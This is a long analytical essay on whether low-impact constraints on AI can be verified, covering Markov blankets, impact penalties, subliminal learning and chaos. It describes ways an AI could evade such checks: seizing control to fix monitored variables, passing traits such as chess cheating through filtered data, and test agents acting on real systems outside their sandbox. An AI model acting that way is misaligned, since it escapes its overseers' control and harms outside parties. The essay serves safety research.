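The factor $f_\pi$ describes how the AI's policy $\pi$ turns inputs into outputs, and $g$ describes how the environment responds. Dividing the joint probability by its sum over all $E$ gives the probability of $E$ given $O$ and $S$, and $f_\pi$ cancels. So the environment's response to a given boundary history is the same for every policy, including doing nothing, and the leak $\delta$ is zero.

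In principle, a complete record of everything an AI takes in and puts out separates it from the rest of the world. For the AI that plays its loud minutes when the listener steps off a curb, a record of sound alone is not enough, but a record that also includes what the AI sensed about the listener's position is. If the AI knew the listener's daily route before the record began, the record has to include that as well.

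A complete record is useless for a low-impact constraint. Under the baseline the AI does nothing, so the record of any useful AI almost always differs from the baseline record. The total variation distance between the distributions of the two records is therefore close to 1, and the bound rules nothing out. Summarizing the record with a few coarse numbers can make the distance small again, but the AI can then affect the rest of the world through whatever the summary omits. A developer needs a summary coarse enough to stay nearly unchanged while the AI does its job, yet detailed enough to include everything that matters to the rest of the world, and such a summary may not exist.

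### A blanket for something that moves

A thing is harder to enclose if it can move. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski, posting as abramdemski (2023), presented Sam Eisenstat's argument that blankets cannot represent the boundaries of agents at all. In a causal graph where each node is a small region of space at a particular moment, a blanket is a fixed set of nodes. You can draw one around an animal that sits still or walks in a straight line, but not around one that goes left or right depending on what it sees. If the set covers both paths, it encloses a lot of empty air, and if it covers only the places where the animal is certain to be, it misses some of the animal. Finding out later which way the animal went doesn't help, because a blanket is defined by the probabilities before anyone knows the outcome. The same difficulty would arise for an AI that might copy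 itself to another server.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this argument covers only blankets that cut the graph along its nodes. More generally, a blanket can be any random variable that makes two parts of the world independent once you know it. One example from the discussion is the temperature at the surface of the skin, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted the point and marked the post as no longer endorsed.

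Wentworth conceded that the simplest setup still lacks a way to specify where the agent is. Demski noted in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* that the broader definition probably has a drawback. If the variables don't have to fit into an underlying causal graph, we may no longer be able to tell which are inputs and which are outputs.

For a low-impact constraint, I would count that as a serious loss.

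Statistical independence in past data shows how the world responded to the AI's past behavior, but the premise that there is no bypass route also covers what would happen if the AI did something new.

Software can find at least some moving boundaries. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that labels each small element of a system as part of an object, its boundary or its environment, and lets the labels change over time. It correctly labeled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a simple cell and a simulated burning fuse, where the flame keeps moving to new material. These systems are much simpler than an AI on the internet, and Beck and Ramstead caution that a Markov blanket indicates one possible way to divide a system in two and nothing else.

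### Feedback, snapshots and histories

The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes anything with a Markov blanket as if it were drawing inferences about its surroundings. How widely the theory applies therefore depends on how common blankets are in nature, so its supporters and critics have worked out when blankets occur.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied simple linear systems with random noise, in which the interior and the environment interact only through a boundary. They found that once such a system has settled down, the interior and the environment are usually still statistically dependent, even given the boundary's present state. With weak interactions, this leftover dependence comes mainly from boundary variables that act on both sides. The leftover correlation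 is approximately the sum, over these variables, of the strength of each one's effect on the environment times the strength of its effect on the interior, divided by four. With two such variables and all strengths at 0.1, the correlation is about 0.005, and doubling the strengths roughly quadruples it.

In the dam example, suppose the river was high yesterday and is back to normal today. The fields are still wet, and the AI still has yesterday's reading in memory. Today's river level therefore doesn't separate the AI from the fields, because both still reflect yesterday's high water, which no longer shows in the river.

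The same thing happens in less tidy systems. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) simulates two copies of the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable model of chaos, joined through one variable each. Over 10 million runs, the simulations showed clear dependence across the boundary, but almost none when the copies were disconnected. Earlier work had found a blanket in this system, but only after approximating its distribution with a bell curve. The paper also calculates the exact behavior of networks of six on-off units. When the units influenced each other symmetrically, the blanket was perfect. When the influences were asymmetric, some dependence remained across the boundary, and it tended to increase the further the network was from equilibrium. *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*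 (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) concludes that feedback makes blankets "highly unusual" in living systems.

Supporters of the theory reply that these systems are too small. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derived the exact conditions for a blanket when the settled distribution is a bell curve. If interactions are local, so that each part affects only a few others, the terms that prevent a blanket vanish with high probability as the system grows. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) goes further, claiming that essentially all physical systems have blankets. Heins and Da Costa leave open whether real systems are local enough. An AI with an internet connection seems unlikely to be, since it can send a message to almost anyone.

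Most of this dispute is about snapshots, but the bounds in the previous section use full histories. A record of the river's level on every past day includes yesterday's flood. Beck and Ramstead point out that a blanket can hold for whole histories in systems where it fails for snapshots. So feedback alone doesn't defeat a low-impact constraint when the verifier checks full histories, but it can when the verifier checks only the final state of the boundary variables or their monthly averages.

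Beck and Ramstead state their result too generally, because they include boundary variables that respond to both sides at once. In the earlier example, the switch's position depends on both the AI and the hidden setting, and knowing the switch's whole history still leaves the AI and the setting dependent. The result holds if each boundary variable responds directly to only one side, as in Critch's division into inputs and outputs.

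### A blanket in the model

A verifier could prove that the boundary variables form a blanket in the world model without showing that they form one in the real world. Bruineberg and colleagues think that much of the literature on the free energy principle wrongly treats a blanket in a model as a blanket in the world. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries, and argue that evidence that Pearl blankets are useful is not evidence that Friston blankets exist.

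Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is a 2013 simulation by Friston of a primordial soup, in which particles drift in a fluid and act on each other through mechanical and electrochemical forces. To find a blanket, Friston drew a network of which particles affect which, took the eight most densely connected nodes as the interior, and applied the rule about causes and effects. The blanket surrounds the interior like a cell membrane. But the network contains only the electrochemical forces, and Bruineberg and colleagues could find no justification for leaving out the mechanical ones. They also show, in a network of 20 variables, that choosing a different node as the interior gives a different blanket.

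A developer could make the same mistake with the headphones. If the AI affects the listener only through loudness in the developer's model, then loudness is a blanket in that model, no matter what the AI says.

### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein take the other approach, under the heading "Twenty billion questions". Their listed variables can be consequences of the harm rather than steps between the AI and the harm, just as a smoke detector responds to a fire without being part of its cause. A route that bypasses the variables is then not a problem in itself, as long as the resulting harm changes at least one of them.

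The premise is that every large change in the rest of the world that people would care about shifts the listed variables enough to notice. Screening off instead requires the AI's influence on the rest of the world to pass through those variables.

In their setup, a signal has to pass through a wire to turn on the AI, and some unstable gas has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through. The world without the AI is then a real possibility with a probability of its own, which gives the baseline. The penalty is the measure mentioned earlier, the largest change in the probability of any cell $c$, where a cell is one combination of values of all the variables:

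$$R = \max_c \big|\Pr(c \mid X) - \Pr(c \mid \neg X)\big|.$$

The AI maximizes $u - \mu R$, where $u$ is a bounded score for its task and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein admit in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to whatever values it wanted. The penalty is meant to apply before the AI gets that far, so the premise is that the AI must disturb at least one variable before it can control them all. This is plausible if the AI gains power by building factories or seizing power stations. It is much less plausible if the AI wins over a few dozen officials, which need not affect the air pressure in Dhaka or the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io, two of the variables Armstrong and Levinstein suggest.

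Another difficulty is that the list can't include the AI's own electricity consumption, because that would change as soon as the AI was turned on. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using the whole county's consumption instead, where the AI's share is likely to be too small to distinguish from normal variation. But if that variation hides the AI's ordinary operation, it will also hide a harmful use of electricity on the same scale.

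### Testing the penalty on 30 variables

Even if the premise is true, the penalty may not reflect the disturbance, as the earlier example of a million cells suggests. Thirty yes-or-no variables give $2^{30}$ cells, or about a billion. Suppose the first variable ("an elected government is in office", say) is always yes without the AI and always no with it, while the other 29 are fair coins in both cases. The two distributions are then spread evenly over opposite halves of the cells. Each occupied cell has a probability of $1/2^{29}$, so $R$ is about 2 in a billion, even though the total variation distance is 1, its maximum.

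Armstrong and Levinstein expected each added variable to make it harder for the AI to find a loophole, because it would have to satisfy all the constraints at once. But unpredictable variables also split the cells, which shrinks $R$. With 60 variables, overthrowing the government gives an $R$ of about 2 in a billion billion.

No value of $\mu$, however large, solves this problem, because $R$ doesn't rank changes in the right order. Suppose another AI leaves the government alone and, one time in a million, sets the 29 coins to a fixed pattern. That adds a probability of one in a million to a single cell, so $R$ is about 500 times as large as for the overthrow.

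The table compares $R$ with the total variation distance over all the variables together and with the largest change in the probability of any single variable.

| What the AI changes | $R$ | Total variation distance | Largest change in one variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable goes from always yes to always no; 29 stay fair coins | 2 in a billion | 1 | 1 |
| One time in a million, 29 fair coins take a fixed pattern | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million |
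| 30 fair coins, but the number of yeses goes from always even to always odd | 2 in a billion | 1 | 0 |
| A billion independent coins each go from 50% to 50.01% | practically 0 | 0.998 | 0.0001 |

Total variation distance gets the first three rows right, fits the bounds in the previous section, and is the better choice for a short list of variables. With billions of variables, it is far too strict, and any AI that did anything would probably fail. In the last row, each coin changes by a hundredth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice, but a billion such changes together make the two worlds almost perfectly distinguishable.

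Comparing variables one at a time fixes the problem in the last row but misses the change in the third, where every coin, and even every group of 29 coins, behaves exactly as before. As in the smaller switch example, only the relationship between the variables changes. The feature-by-feature measure $D$ from Naiff and Goel's review would catch this change because it compares individual cases. Tiny shifts also have little effect on $D$ if the features are continuous quantities. But $D$ takes the largest deviation in any feature, and with a billion features, some chaotic one will nearly always deviate a lot.

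Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals helps explain these failures. It takes a large set of utility functions, which assign a value to each possible world, and measures the largest change in the expected value of any of them. If the set contains every function with values between 0 and 1, this measure is the total variation distance. If it contains only functions that change gradually, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the measure is the Wasserstein distance. If it contains only functions that assign 1 to a single cell and 0 to all the others, the measure is $R$. Nobody has values like that, since people care about things like whether there is an elected government, which is a fact about half a billion cells at once.

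The best measure would therefore use a set of functions that includes everything people care about and little else. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or another superintelligence, could choose a set likely to contain actual human values. That might well work better than $R$, but it brings back the question of what people value, which a catch-all was supposed to avoid.

### Could a few variables nearly suffice?

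Both approaches would be easier if only a few quantities carried information over long distances, and Wentworth's work gives some reason to hope for this. Suppose the AI is surrounded by a series of shells, each of which screens off everything inside it from everything outside. By the data-processing inequality, information about the AI can't increase from one shell to the next. It also can't fall below zero, so it must eventually level off, and whatever is left passes from shell to shell almost unchanged. In a gas, for example, collisions soon scramble the details of individual molecules but conserve totals such as energy.

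*Natural Latents*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, makes the idea of a good summary precise. For a set of observations divided into parts, a variable is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the parts are independent of each other once you know the variable. The second, redundancy, is that the parts all carry the same information about the variable, so you could lose one part and still recover the variable. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium, the earlier example of screening off, also meets the second condition, because every chunk of the gas has the same temperature.

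The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about the observations but may explain them with completely different hidden variables. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's exactly when hers is a natural latent. Anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can then work out the value of hers. If the boundary variables in a world model were natural latents, they would not be an arbitrary human choice, because even a very different mind that explained the same observations would have to keep track of them.

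The theorem makes substantial assumptions. *Natural Latents* states explicitly that Alice and Bob must agree on the observations and on how to divide them into parts. Each agent's hidden variables must also fully explain how the parts depend on each other. The exact version relies heavily on some probabilities being exactly zero. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* describes how to relax both conditions to approximate ones, which is the case that matters for real systems.

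The theorem describes what follows if a natural latent exists, but it doesn't show that one exists in any particular case. It also applies to a given probability distribution, which an AI can change. An AI that could move individual molecules could arrange them to spell out the same random message in two distant chunks of gas without changing the temperature. The chunks would then no longer be independent given the temperature, because reading the message in one would tell you the message in the other.

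An AI doesn't need to move molecules to do this, because computer networks already copy text exactly. An email arrives on the other side of the world with every letter intact, so its wording passes from shell to shell unchanged. Wentworth's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a few numbers to be enough for an AI that can send messages.

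## What bypass routes have been found in practice?

The wording of an email is an obvious way to bypass a few coarse numbers. Other routes have surprised the systems' builders. The first well-documented ones come from circuits that nobody designed by hand.

### Circuits that used more than their wiring

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary search to find a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit was confined to a 10-by-10 corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of logic cells that can be rewired by software. A string of 1,800 bits set each cell's function and the connections between cells. The search started with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip, scored it by how much its output differed between the two tones, and bred the next 50 mostly from the higher-scoring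 ones.

The circuit had no clock or external timing components. Each cell passes a signal on in under 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone takes 100,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought the task impossible. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit made no visible errors.

Thompson then traced every wire that could lead to the output, and separately froze cells at constant values to see which ones the circuit could do without. It needed only 32 cells. Some of them had no connected path to the output, and freezing one of these badly degraded the circuit even though its output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

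This directly violates the first premise, because the wiring diagram was supposed to list every path by which one cell could affect another and did not. Thompson found the missing influence by intervening on the cells, and studying the diagram longer would not have revealed it.

The circuit also depended on conditions that nobody had specified. It worked across the 10-degree temperature range the chip was exposed to during the search, but began to make mistakes when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the best design onto a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. A digital designer's model would treat the two regions as identical, which is the kind of error the fifth premise has to bound.

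In a later experiment, the bypass route was a radio signal from outside the circuit. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal by itself, in this case at 25 kHz, using ten transistors joined by programmable switches. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Some circuits didn't oscillate stably but still scored well, because they amplified radio signals from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board serving as the aerial. Those signals were steady enough to pass as oscillation over the 2 milliseconds of measurement.

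Some of the working oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had relied on the oscilloscope that was measuring them. Bird and Layzell also report that the circuits failed to oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit.

The radio matters for the second premise, which fails if an AI reacts to something the model leaves out. A complete record of the AI's inputs and outputs would prevent this, but only if the developers know what the inputs are. They would have had little reason to record radio signals here, since nobody had given these circuits a receiver. Software can also pick up more than its operators intend. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on an open-source agent it had placed in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from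 other systems. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Thompson and Layzell deliberately dropped the design rules that normally stop components from interacting in unplanned ways, to see what a search could do without them. Their circuits show that a search that rewards only the result may use any physical effect that helps, whether or not the designer's description includes it. They are not evidence that ordinary chips, which normally follow those rules, have such routes to the same degree.

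### A love of cats in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

The usual experiment uses two copies of the same model. Researchers give the first copy, the teacher, a standing instruction to love cats, and then ask it only to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that isn't purely numbers in the right format, and train the second copy, the student, on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student about its favorite animal in fifty different ways, it often names the cat.

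Later papers repeated the experiment with other traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied animal preferences, and *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complex behavior.

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Student's behavior | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves wolves | 10,000 number lists | Mentions wolves in 50.4% of answers | 8.9% before training | Nief and colleagues |
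| Cheats at chess | 100,000 number lists | Cheats in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | 90,000 number lists | Answers in French 23.5% of the time | 0.0% if the name is a man's | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Counts letters well | 11,000 answers to unrelated requests | Counts correctly 59.8% of the time | 27.3% before training | Dubiński and colleagues |

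In the chess game, the model faces an engine that it can beat only by tampering with the game. For this trait and the French rule, the student learned from both the lists and the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). The student also learned the French rule from the lists alone, but more weakly and with 50 times as many lists.

The chess result gives a rough figure for the leak $\delta$. Let the boundary variable be the filter's verdict that an answer contains only numbers. Dubiński and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers that had not been made to cheat, and the verdict was the same for those numbers. These students cheated in at most 7.3 percent of games. The same boundary value therefore led to cheating rates about 51 percentage points apart, so $\delta$ is about 0.5 or more. (Each student played only 64 games, so the estimate is noisy.)

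The effect is easy to miss if the student is tested under a different system prompt from the one used in training. Nief and colleagues trained one student under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers under that prompt, but in 0.9 percent under the model's usual system prompt.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found transfer between copies of one model but not between different models. They support this with a theoretical argument that if teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs moves it toward the teacher, even in ways unrelated to those outputs.

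Dubiński and colleagues found the same limit for letter counting. A student model from a different family than the teacher scored 9.5 percent after training on the skilled teacher's answers, while a control student scored 9.3 percent. The first student could learn the task, since it scored 80.9 percent after direct training.

A preference can pass from teacher to student even when they don't share a starting model, though much less often and more weakly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials on small models and counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different initial weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19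 percent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the question. This shift, a steering vector, has some effects that follow from its meaning, such as naming cats, and others that are accidents of the particular model, such as slightly favoring certain numbers. A student learns to reproduce the numbers by acquiring a similar shift, which also makes it fond of cats. A different model has different accidental effects, so learning the same numbers doesn't make it fond of cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher but left the instruction in place, the student acquired almost no fondness for cats.

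A steering vector probably doesn't capture everything a student learns from its teacher. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to imitate a small random neural network, and a student picked up part of that skill from unrelated text. A steering vector fitted directly to the task did as well as the student on familiar kinds of input. On inputs that fell between those in the training data, the vector explained 11 percent of the variation, while the student explained 29 percent.

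### What a filter on meaning misses

A filter that checks each answer for mentions of cats can miss a signal in how often each number occurs across thousands of answers, because no single answer contains anything to reject. To test this, Tang and colleagues took the first number from each of a biased teacher's 10,000 answers and counted how often each value came up. They then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order. How much of the preference the frequencies carried depended on the model. The new lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in one family of small models, but only 5 to 36 percent in another family. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

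If the student trains only on the text, using the complete text as the boundary variable removes the leak, but it has the same drawback as using a complete record of an AI's inputs and outputs. Over enough lists, slight differences in number frequencies make a cat-loving teacher's data almost perfectly distinguishable from a neutral teacher's, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

Even an inspector who reads the complete text can miss a bypass route. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote all the text, a filter removed anything about the target animal, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. The student still picked up the teacher's preference for that animal. Removing animal names from the teacher's probabilities sharply reduced the transfer, but did not eliminate it when the teacher and student were the same model.

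Stricter filters have had mixed results. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary requests while favoring something, such as the United Kingdom. A second language model, told what the teacher favors, removes answers with even subtle signs of it. Students trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference, and this can happen even when they come from a different model family. But people and language models could often find faint traces of the preference in those answers, so at least part of the transfer happens because the filter misses them.

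Feng and colleagues also tested limiting how much training could change the student, a remedy that resembles a low-impact constraint. This strengthened the side effects, which they had expected it to suppress. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student named the cat 87 percent of the time if each of its weight matrices could change along only one direction, compared with 3 percent if all its weights could change freely.

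That comparison isn't quite a test of small changes against large ones, because a student confined to a few directions can still move a long way along them, and Feng and colleagues reported the training settings that gave the strongest transfer. But penalizing the size of the change had a similar effect. With 10,000 lists, a student with 256 directions barely picked up the preference without a penalty, but with one it picked it up about as strongly as a student with eight directions and no penalty, or more so.

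Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with less freedom tends toward loving cats because that is a simpler change to the model than memorizing thousands of lists. This may not hold for complicated traits. They also cite work in which penalizing departures from the original model's outputs limited a different side effect of training. Still, their result is a warning about the fourth premise, because a developer who measures how much a model's weights change may learn little about how much its behavior changes.

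(Nief and colleagues had concluded that subliminal learning occurs only when training is confined to a few directions. Both Feng and colleagues and Tang and colleagues later produced it without that restriction, although the former needed far more data.)

### Agents that acted outside their tests

In 2026, AI developers and AISI disclosed several cases in which AI agents under test affected real systems outside the test. In July, OpenAI revealed that during an internal evaluation, its agents had breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the behavior as unintended and said the agents were running without the safeguards used in its public products. They behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and plenty of time to attempt it.

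SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes another case, in which outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said that the field had no clear standard for reporting such behavior.

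AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times on a simulated network, with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

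AISI noticed the behavior three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a research system. It had no monitoring specific to the exercise. AISI does not call this an escape because it had deliberately turned on internet access.

The case bears on the first premise because the evaluators had provided that connection so that agents could download tools, and did not anticipate that agents would use it to act on people. It also bears on the second premise because one agent left public messages that agents in other runs found and used. Something outside the simulated network was therefore influencing several runs that looked separate.

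Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models were given a wrong description of their test. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. A proof that relied on the description would not have applied to the actual network. The fifth premise failed in these incidents, and a tighter limit on the modeled effects would not have fixed that.

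### How much the cases can support

None of these systems ran under a verified low-impact constraint, so none of the cases shows a proved bound failing. They show that bypass routes exist, but some are better evidence than others of routes that a careful modeler would miss. An internet connection is an obvious thing to include in a world model, and a verifier that had to allow for anything an agent might send over it would probably have rejected the AISI exercise. Subliminal learning is stronger evidence because the trait passed through the same channel the researchers were filtering, even though the filter worked as designed.

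These cases are weak evidence of how common such routes are. The 8 percent rate in AISI's test (10 of 122 runs) came with some safeguards disabled, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look unsolvable by legitimate means. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious as its four. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that subliminal learning does not occur robustly across all biases, models and training methods.

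Better figures would require better incident reporting. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases from company documents and other sources, notes that public accounts often contain very little information. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in the country's AI safety framework. Outside researchers could count the posts on the German wiki only because it had kept its edit history.

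## Do small changes in the modeled variables have small effects?

Even if a developer has closed every bypass route, the continuity premise still has to hold, with a Lipschitz constant $L$ that is finite and not too large. In the puddle example, $L$ was 0.2 liters for each kilometer per hour. It is much harder to name such a number for the weather or an election.

### Ten percent per step

When one step feeds into the next, their Lipschitz constants multiply. If a disturbance can grow by at most 10 percent per step, then $L = 1.1$ for one step and $L = 1.1^{50}$, or about 117, for 50 steps. For 100 steps it is about 14,000, and for 200 steps about 190 million.

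Chaotic systems really do amplify small disturbances like this. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the standard formulas for the size of a disturbance after time $t$ and for the time $T$ it takes to reach some size $\Delta$:

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}, \qquad T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the initial size and $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is the growth rate. At 10 percent per step, $\lambda$ is about 0.095.

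Because of the logarithm, making the constraint a thousand times stricter adds only about 72 steps. A stricter constraint also doesn't reduce errors in the model, which grow in the same way. If the model's predictions are off by 0.01 both with the AI and under the baseline, the bound after 50 steps is $117 \times 2 \times 0.01$, or about 2.3, even if the AI changes nothing in the model.

This is a worst case, and many systems damp disturbances. If each step multiplies a disturbance by 0.9, about half a percent of it is left after 50 steps. Even in a chaotic system, a disturbance stops growing once it is as large as the system's normal variation. An AI that disturbs the weather may cause a storm on a day that would have been sunny, but the weather stays within its normal range.

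### A horizon that no constraint extends

If disturbances grow exponentially, a strict enough constraint always works in principle. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that this is not true for some fluids. He argued that in a flow with eddies of many sizes, two almost identical states become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, and that making the initial difference smaller does not lengthen that time.

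Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the idea with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and ignores the variation inside each box. Suppose it makes good forecasts for 7 days. Halving the size of the boxes removes the error at the old smallest scale. But smaller eddies change faster, so if errors at the new smallest scale grow twice as fast, the forecast gains only 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days, and the total never exceeds

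$$7\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}.$$

Valadão and colleagues give the corresponding ratio for turbulence. An eddy's lifetime is proportional to its size to the power 2/3, and a disturbance needs about one lifetime to spread to eddies twice as large. Halving the size therefore multiplies the spreading time by 0.63. When these times are added up, a disturbance takes about 2.7 lifetimes of the largest eddies to reach them from infinitely small ones. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) finds the same kind of series in a model where copies of a flow start identical and differ only in their thermal noise, the random motion of molecules.

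The effect on continuity is easiest to see with two specks of dust. In turbulent air, they drift apart at a speed proportional to the cube root of the distance $r$ between them. In suitable units,

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = r^{1/3}, \qquad r(t) = \left(r_0^{2/3} + \tfrac23 t\right)^{3/2}.$$

The table compares this with exponential growth, $dr/dt = r$, at time $t = 1.5$.

| Distance at the start | Distance later, exponential growth | Distance later, turbulent air |
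|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 1.015 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000045 | 1.00015 |
| 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 |

With exponential growth, specks that start a thousand times closer together end up a thousand times closer together. In turbulent air, starting that much closer makes almost no difference to how far apart they end up, so no finite $L$ exists. If the specks start at exactly the same point, the equation doesn't determine what happens, and they can stay together forever or separate at any moment.

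In real air, viscosity smooths out the smallest motions. Below the size of the smallest eddies, disturbances grow exponentially again, so $L$ is finite but extremely large. Valadão and colleagues give a formula for how small a disturbance must be to stay below that level for one lifetime of the largest eddies. With their figures for the atmosphere, it must be about one part in $10^{13{,}700}$ of the wind speed. Thermal noise is far larger than that. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024), Bandak and colleagues found that the effects of this noise alone can reach the largest eddies within a few of their lifetimes. They used a simplified model because nobody can simulate the full equations at such scales.

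In *The real butterfly effect* (2014), Palmer, Döring and Seregin reviewed the evidence and considered it an open question whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, have a finite horizon in Lorenz's sense. But they thought simulations and real forecasts pointed to one in practice, for disturbances that are small compared with weather systems but still much larger than the scale at which viscosity takes over. Eyink and Goldenfeld report in *Beyond chaos* (2025) that mathematicians have since proved the effect in several toy models. Simulations also show it in realistic fluid equations, starting from infinitely sharp boundaries between two layers of fluid. Laboratory experiments on drifting particles remain inconclusive.

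Palmer linked the question to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which was then unsolved. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that solutions can develop a singularity in finite time, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a machine-checked version of the proof. This does not settle whether the horizon is finite. *Blow-up and uniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to forced Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) constructs flows that develop singularities but are still the only solution, within a standard class, for their starting state. *Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation* (2025) shows that one starting state can lead to different flows, but that state is itself singular. Neither paper shows a finite horizon for a smooth starting state.

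It is also unclear how often the effect limits forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors at the largest scales dominated in ensemble forecasts of two winter storms, which suggests that many regional forecasts fail before the smallest eddies matter. Some disturbances also die out. In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng conclude that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because molecular friction dominates at that scale. Valadão and colleagues found in a simplified model that such a disturbance first shrinks, often by several orders of magnitude, and then grows back, unless it has already fallen to the level of thermal noise. But an AI that runs a dam makes much larger disturbances than a butterfly does, so we can't assume they will die out.

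A verifier can miss all this if it relies on a learned world model. Palmer describes a 2023 test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig compared pairs of forecasts whose starting states differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. The difference grew quickly in physics-based models but not in Pangu, an AI weather model. According to Palmer, this is because small-scale errors in real observations are always about as large as they can get, so the training data never show them growing. If a verifier measured $L$ inside a model like that, it would get a number that is too small for the real atmosphere.

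### One person in a crowd

Human societies can respond sharply to small changes for reasons unrelated to turbulence. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people deciding whether to riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99.

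The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

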